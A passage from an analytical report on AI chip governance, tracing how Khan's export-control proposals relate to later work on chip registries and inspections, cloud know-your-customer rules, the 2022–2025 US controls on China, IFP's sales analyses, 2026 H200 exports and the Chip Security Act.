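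Khan and the later authors would exempt consumer devices. Shavit argues on ethical grounds that enforcing rules on every computer would mean policing what people do on their own machines. Sastry and colleagues show that the target can be narrow, estimating that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

For the registry, the 2024 paper cites Shavit and a 2023 report on chip smuggling by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It does not cite Khan's proposal, and Shavit's 70 references include no work by Khan. Shavit names Hwang as an early source, as the 2024 paper does, and cites a Wikipedia list for the statement that fewer than two dozen fabs can make chips at 14 nm or below. Khan proposed reporting chip sales earlier, but the documents do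 not show that the registry came from his proposal.

### From sales records to inspections

Sales reports do not show how owners use their chips. Shavit tried to close this gap with three connected measures.

Each chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) would occasionally copy part of the chip's memory. During training, that memory holds some of the model's weights, the numbers it learns. The firmware would save a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that an inspector could check later. It would take these snapshots at random times, because otherwise a developer could cheat by swapping in false weights just before a scheduled snapshot.

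The developer would meanwhile keep a training transcript with the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector could rerun short stretches of training to check whether the process described in the transcript produces the saved weights. The two would do this on a trusted cluster so that the inspector never sees the developer's confidential data. But no one had yet found a way to check transcripts that was provably hard to fool, and Shavit left this as an open problem.

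The third measure is a directory of chip owners. Without it, a developer could secretly buy chips and train on them. Governments would monitor production at the few advanced fabs and record each transfer until the chip reached its final owner. Packaging plants are more widely spread than fabs, so wafers would need secure transport between the two. Khan, Mann and Peterson had likewise found that packaging offered little leverage.

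With a complete directory, inspectors can check a random sample of chips. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the chips carry evidence of a forbidden training run. The chance that *s* randomly chosen chips all miss it is (1 − *q*)ˢ. To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors therefore need a sample of at least

*s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*).

The fraction *q* is the share of chips that the run uses, multiplied by the chance that a chip saved a snapshot in the period. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it about a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days.

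In a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, a month-long run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 1,300 chips, so *q* is about 0.012%. A 90% chance of detection would then require nearly 19,000 inspections a month. Shavit puts the yearly total at about 232,000, which would take about 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021. A run ten times larger would need about a tenth as many inspections.

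The calculation covers only chips that appear in the directory and have the right firmware. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Shavit's system therefore depends more on Khan's premise that a few places make all the advanced chips than export controls do. A smuggled chip weakens an export control slightly, but a country with a large hidden stockpile could train a forbidden model that no inspection could find.

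Khan wanted the United States and its allies to be able to withhold chips from dangerous users, while Shavit wanted rivals to be able to verify each other's promises. Shavit suggested that Washington might lift some restrictions on China if both governments could agree on permitted uses and check compliance. His model was nuclear arms control, which depends on the consent of the countries inspected, whereas Khan's preferred legal tool, the foreign-produced direct product rule, works without that consent.

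### Checking cloud customers

Khan treated cloud computing mainly as a loophole in chip controls. Egan and Heim also wanted to close the loophole, but they thought governments could control cloud computing better than exported chips. A cloud provider can see how much computation a customer uses and can cut off access at any time, while an exporter cannot take a chip back after selling it.

They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers for much the same reason Khan opposed a broad ban on chip sales. American companies would lose business while China built up its own supply. They suggested the government could instead require a licence before providers sold large amounts of compute to organizations on the Entity List, an American list of foreign parties subject to trade restrictions. Khan had suggested a similar licensing rule.

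Khan's version resembles Egan and Heim's and came more than two years earlier, but they credit other sources. They write that Microsoft and AI researchers had already proposed know-your-customer checks, and they take the design from banking. Sastry and colleagues credit Egan and Heim and other publications from 2023.

The banking model addresses buyers who rent chips through shell companies, a problem Khan had raised but not solved. Egan and Heim propose that providers identify a customer's beneficial owners, the people who actually control the company or own at least a quarter of it. Providers would also verify company records, watch for changes in use and report customers who matched a high-risk profile.

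American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers have split their deposits into smaller amounts to avoid being reported. An AI developer could similarly split a training project across several accounts or providers. Khan's purchase threshold, whose level he did not specify, would have had the same weakness. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to detect such splitting, although American antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other.

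Their most important addition was a threshold based on total operations. Cloud providers already charge by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this total without looking at a customer's data. The total also predicts a model's capability better than process nodes or purchase sizes do. The threshold would have to change over time, since better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less computation.

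Executive Order 14110, issued by President Biden in October 2023, used the same kind of measure. It set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also called for checks on foreign customers who bought enough cloud computing to reach the general threshold.

Sastry and colleagues argue that such a rule would affect only large companies, because reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. But they calculated that cost for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. At the same prices, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $520 million, which strengthens their argument.

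### Safety aims and later citations

Khan had cited unsafe conduct as one reason to restrict sales. Later authors made safety a central purpose and applied it to American developers as well. Egan and Heim suggest that access to large amounts of compute could depend on safe development practices and cybersecurity standards. Sastry and colleagues describe stronger measures, including chips that need a renewable digital licence and training runs that several parties must approve. They call these technical measures highly speculative and warn that attackers or governments could abuse them.

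Later safety research often cites the 2024 framework for premises that Khan helped to establish. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites it for the claims that chips are detectable, easy to count and produced through a concentrated supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also cites it for supply concentration. The framework's section on concentration cites Miller, the regulators and the analysts, but not Khan, so his name can drop out of the record even where the argument remains close to his.

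*The Closing Window* (2026) is especially close to Khan's work. Like Khan, it recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep advanced production in a few places. But its criterion for judging a country is whether that country would be likely to comply with a future system for verifying limits on AI, and its reason for keeping production concentrated is to give inspectors fewer fabs to monitor.

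## What later research and events revised, 2022–2026

In October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The equipment controls resembled Khan's 2021 advice, but the chip controls went further than he had recommended because they also applied to ordinary commercial buyers.

### The October 2022 controls

American policy had previously dealt with Chinese technology companies one at a time. Nordin (2023) called the new restrictions unprecedented in scope because they targeted the entire semiconductor supply chain, including exports from allied countries.

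The equipment rules for logic chips, the processors that perform calculations, applied to Chinese fabs that used non-planar transistors or a 16/14 nm process or better. Khan had considered 16 nm as a threshold for equipment and had suggested the non-planar test for his AI chip proposal. The resemblance is weak evidence that officials took the threshold from him, because chipmakers had switched to non-planar transistors at around that node, which made it an obvious choice.

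Khan also worked in the Biden administration, at the White House National Security Council and the Commerce Department. Those jobs gave him a chance to influence policy, but they do not show that he wrote any particular rule.

| | Khan's advice, 2021 | Policy, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Normally deny EUV and argon fluoride immersion machines | No EUV sales; some immersion machines still on sale in 2025 |
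| Node at which equipment controls begin | 28 nm or 16 nm | 16/14 nm, or non-planar transistors |
| Allies | Act jointly from the start | United States first, Japan and the Netherlands in 2023 |
| AI chips for commercial buyers | Broadly permit | Restricted above performance limits; case-by-case sales of one stronger chip approved in December 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Not among his eight options | Restricted across China from December 2024 |

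The government was more lenient on lithography than Khan. Adamson, Khan and two colleagues (2025) noted that most Chinese buyers could still purchase ASML's NXT:1980, an immersion machine capable of 7 nm production. They wrote the paper, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

The government was stricter on chips than Khan had proposed. He would have exempted most commercial buyers, but the 2022 rule set performance limits for all buyers in China. It restricted chips that combined fast calculation with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling. The Commerce Department found that the slower versions gave Chinese customers "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to an analysis published by The Republic of Agora (2025). In October 2023 the department extended the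 controls to many more chips and machines and stopped using connection speed as a test.

### Memory, connections and better algorithms

The dispute over connection speed exposed a gap in Khan's early analysis. He and Mann had judged chips mainly by process node and calculations per unit of energy. Memory and networking now matter as well, and a chip made on an advanced node can be weak in either.

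Nvidia's H20, designed for China under the 2023 limits, is weak for training but strong for inference. To generate text with a language model, a chip reads the model's weights from memory for each new piece of text and does relatively little arithmetic. If a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and the memory delivers 3.2 terabytes a second, the chip can read them at most 32 times a second, however fast its arithmetic circuits are. At 4 terabytes a second, the limit rises to 40. When the chip serves many users at once, each reading produces text for all of them, but the memory remains a bottleneck.

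AI chips get this speed from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory packaged beside the processor. China makes very little of it. Adamson and colleagues cited forecasts that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce 40,000 stacks in 2025 and 2.2 million in 2026. The 2026 output would be enough for 275,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, which together have the processing power of about 55,000 Nvidia B300s.

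They cited forecasts of Huawei's total 2026 output that range from 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. If the memory forecast is right, Huawei could reach the upper figure only with large amounts of stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Controls on HBM can therefore limit Chinese AI chip production even when SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has enough processors ready for packaging.

Comparing clusters rather than single chips also changes the estimated gap between chip generations. Nvidia advertised a thirtyfold inference advantage for its Blackwell chips over the H200, from the previous Hopper generation. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) attributes much of this figure to favourable assumptions about number formats and network size, and to comparing performance per chip rather than per dollar. After adjusting for these, IFP estimated near parity for many inference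 tasks and up to a fivefold advantage for Blackwell on the tasks that suit it best.

Better algorithms also weaken hardware controls. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present performance in about 27 months (8 × log₂10) without more hardware. The leader can use the better algorithms too, so the gap need not close. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead for much longer than they can keep a rival from reaching any fixed capability.

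Developers also use compute for more than a single large training run. Models that reason at length use more compute for each answer, and Adamson and colleagues thought that leading laboratories probably used most of their development compute for internal research rather than training the models they released. Both trends make a country's total stock of chips more important.

### Did controls keep China behind?

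In April 2020, Khan and Flynn predicted that without foreign equipment China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced fabs "for the foreseeable future". Khan looked a decade ahead in his later reply to Fuller, so ten years is a fair period for testing the prediction.

The allies never kept China from making state-of-the-art chips as Khan defined them in 2020, at 16 nm or below. SMIC had already begun making small numbers of 14 nm chips by then, and Khan and Flynn credited it with 2.6% of world capacity at 16 nm or below. By 2025 it was making 7 nm chips.

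The forecast was more accurate relative to the leading edge, which also advanced. In January 2021, Khan placed China at 14 nm, three generations and six years behind the leading edge of 5 nm. In 2025, China was at 7 nm, again three generations behind the leading edge of 2 nm. TSMC had begun mass production at 7 nm seven years earlier. Khan and Flynn also predicted that the Dutch ban on EUV sales would stop Chinese fabs from progressing beyond 7 nm. Adamson and colleagues still assumed in 2025 that all of China's advanced capacity would remain at 7 nm through 2027, because fabs without EUV machines cannot make 5 nm chips at competitive yields.

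The difference in quantity is larger. Adamson and colleagues estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity at 7 nm and below, adjusted for quality. They also estimated that 12.5% of Huawei's chips and 60% of Nvidia's were usable, which raises the advantage to 170 to 180 times. Five outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, or 1% to 4% of American companies' output.

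Even these figures may overstate what Chinese fabs had achieved. Every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found a processor made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Through 2024, Huawei had illicitly obtained from TSMC 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Khan has an interest in showing that his forecast held, but the production estimates come from other analysts and the teardowns are physical evidence.

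It is too early to judge the forecast over its full decade, which ends in 2030 if counted from the forecast itself, or in 2033 if counted from the start of Dutch and Japanese cooperation on the wider controls. Khan and Flynn also predicted that Chinese fabs at 45 nm and below would face closure as imported machines wore out. This has not happened so far, perhaps because the allies never adopted the complete ban on immersion machines that Khan and Flynn had proposed. IFP cited a forecast that SMIC's production of Huawei AI processors would instead rise about 2.75-fold during 2026.

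### Khan's case against selling chips

By October 2025, Khan opposed selling advanced AI chips even to commercial customers in China. Nvidia wanted to sell the B30A, a version of its B300 with half the performance at about half the price. The B30A would exceed the export limit on processing performance more than 18 times over. Adamson and colleagues calculated that a Chinese laboratory could match an American training cluster by buying more B30As, at about 20% higher cost.

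Their main calculation compares how much new AI compute each country would acquire in 2026. They expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Chinese companies 167,000. Of the American chips not sold to China, 75% would go to customers in the United States and the rest to its partners. With no sales or smuggling to China, the United States would get 5.17 million, or 31 times as many as China.

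They then varied the number of American chips that reached China, and whether manufacturers could expand production to replace them.

| American chips reaching China in 2026 | US advantage if production expands | US advantage if production is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 times | 31 times |
| 4% smuggled | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
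| Up to 45% of all American AI chips | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

The 31-fold lead is the least reliable figure, because it depends on a very small estimate of Chinese production. If China made twice as many chips as estimated, that lead would fall by half, while the 2.4-fold figure would fall by less than a tenth. The argument that large sales would shrink the American lead is therefore more reliable than the estimate of the lead without them. The calculation also counts only new chips. Adamson and colleagues put the American advantage in existing AI supercomputers at about fivefold.

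The Trump administration refused to allow sales of the B30A to China in November 2025 and then considered allowing the H200. In December, IFP applied the same model to the H200 and estimated that a Chinese laboratory using it would pay about 50% more than an American one for equivalent training at 8-bit precision. IFP estimated an American advantage of 1.3 to 4.0 times with unlimited sales, compared with 21 times under a ban without smuggling. If American companies made full use of Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips such as the H200 lack, the advantage would be 2.1 to 6.7 times with unlimited sales and 49 times under the ban.

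Changed circumstances explain part of Khan's new position. In 2021, he feared that American chip companies could not replace their Chinese customers. By 2025, demand was so strong that selling to China might leave fewer chips for everyone else. Khan and Flynn had also favoured chip sales because a ban would send Chinese buyers to Chinese fabs, but Adamson and colleagues argued that those fabs could not make enough chips to meet the extra demand.

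But Khan's aim had also changed. His 2021 plan called for monitored sales to a China that depended on imported chips. In 2025, Adamson and colleagues instead wanted to preserve the largest possible American lead in total compute, which a chip sold to a peaceful Chinese company reduces as much as one sold to an army. This reversed Khan's earlier position on commercial sales, but his advice on equipment hardly changed. The 2025 paper again called for a ban on all immersion lithography exports to China, along with tighter enforcement of the HBM controls.

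### Would sales slow Chinese self-sufficiency?

Supporters of chip sales argue that a ban gives Huawei a captive market. They say that if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips, Huawei would earn less money to improve its own chips and would compete less effectively abroad. The argument resembles Fuller's 2020 warning about chipmaking equipment.

Adamson and colleagues replied that Huawei was short of manufacturing capacity and would sell every chip it could make whether or not Nvidia sold in China. They added that the Chinese government could guarantee Huawei's sales by restricting foreign chips. Chinese regulators had already banned purchases of the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip.

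This is a good answer for the next few years, while fabs and memory limit Huawei's output. It is less convincing in the longer term, because captive customers also give Chinese firms experience, software and a reason to invest in new fabs. But China was spending heavily on chip independence well before 2022, so American controls cannot explain all of it.

Chinese lithography has progressed slowly. The 28 nm immersion machine, already planned in 2021, was reportedly still a prototype in 2025. Adamson and colleagues point out that ASML sold its first immersion machine in 2003, 15 years before TSMC used the technology for 7 nm production. Chinese engineers may need less time, since they know the technology works and have ASML's machines to study.

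### H200 sales in 2026

Shortly after IFP published its December paper, news broke that the Commerce Department would allow H200 exports. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

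The Chinese government also limited imports. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that in August it let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. James wrote that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by then. Domestic firms can dominate a market that is still short of chips, so this does not establish how many chips China can make.

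In November, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter but has since stopped shipping them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would buy about 80,000 chips, or 21,000 B300-equivalents. Even four such quarters would supply less than a tenth of the compute in the smallest B30A sales scenario.

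IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers, and Adamson and colleagues had thought Chinese import restrictions would probably be brief or narrow. The low sales show that American permission alone did not lead to large-scale exports, and that the Chinese government was willing to forgo some compute to protect its own chip industry. They do not refute the analysts' claim that unlimited exports would erode the American lead.

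### The Chip Security Act

The smuggling scenario shows why location checks have become important. In Adamson and colleagues' model, smuggled chips would give China 276,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, more than it would produce domestically. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that helps detect diversion. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

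One possible way to locate a chip is to measure how quickly it answers a message from a server in a known place. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds, round trip, is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slower reply does not prove that someone has moved the chip, because network delays can also slow a reply.

The bill would accept periodic inspections instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that owners could move incriminating chips before a scheduled visit, and argued for random or very short-notice inspections. Shavit had made his chip snapshots random for the same reason. Rehman claims no legal expertise.

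The bill covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, much as Khan's 2021 reporting proposal did. These are standard categories in American export law, so the overlap is not evidence of his influence. The bill would add checks on where the chips are, but like the sales reports Khan proposed, these would not show how owners use them.

Chip companies opposed the bill, although Nvidia privately told its author, Representative Bill Foster, that tracking was technically feasible, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report summarized by Newsroom America. In November, negotiators were considering including the bill in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip restrictions for that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*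 (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that Congress had up to a 65% chance of passing at least a couple of the measures under discussion, which include location trackers and tighter limits on chipmaking equipment (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).
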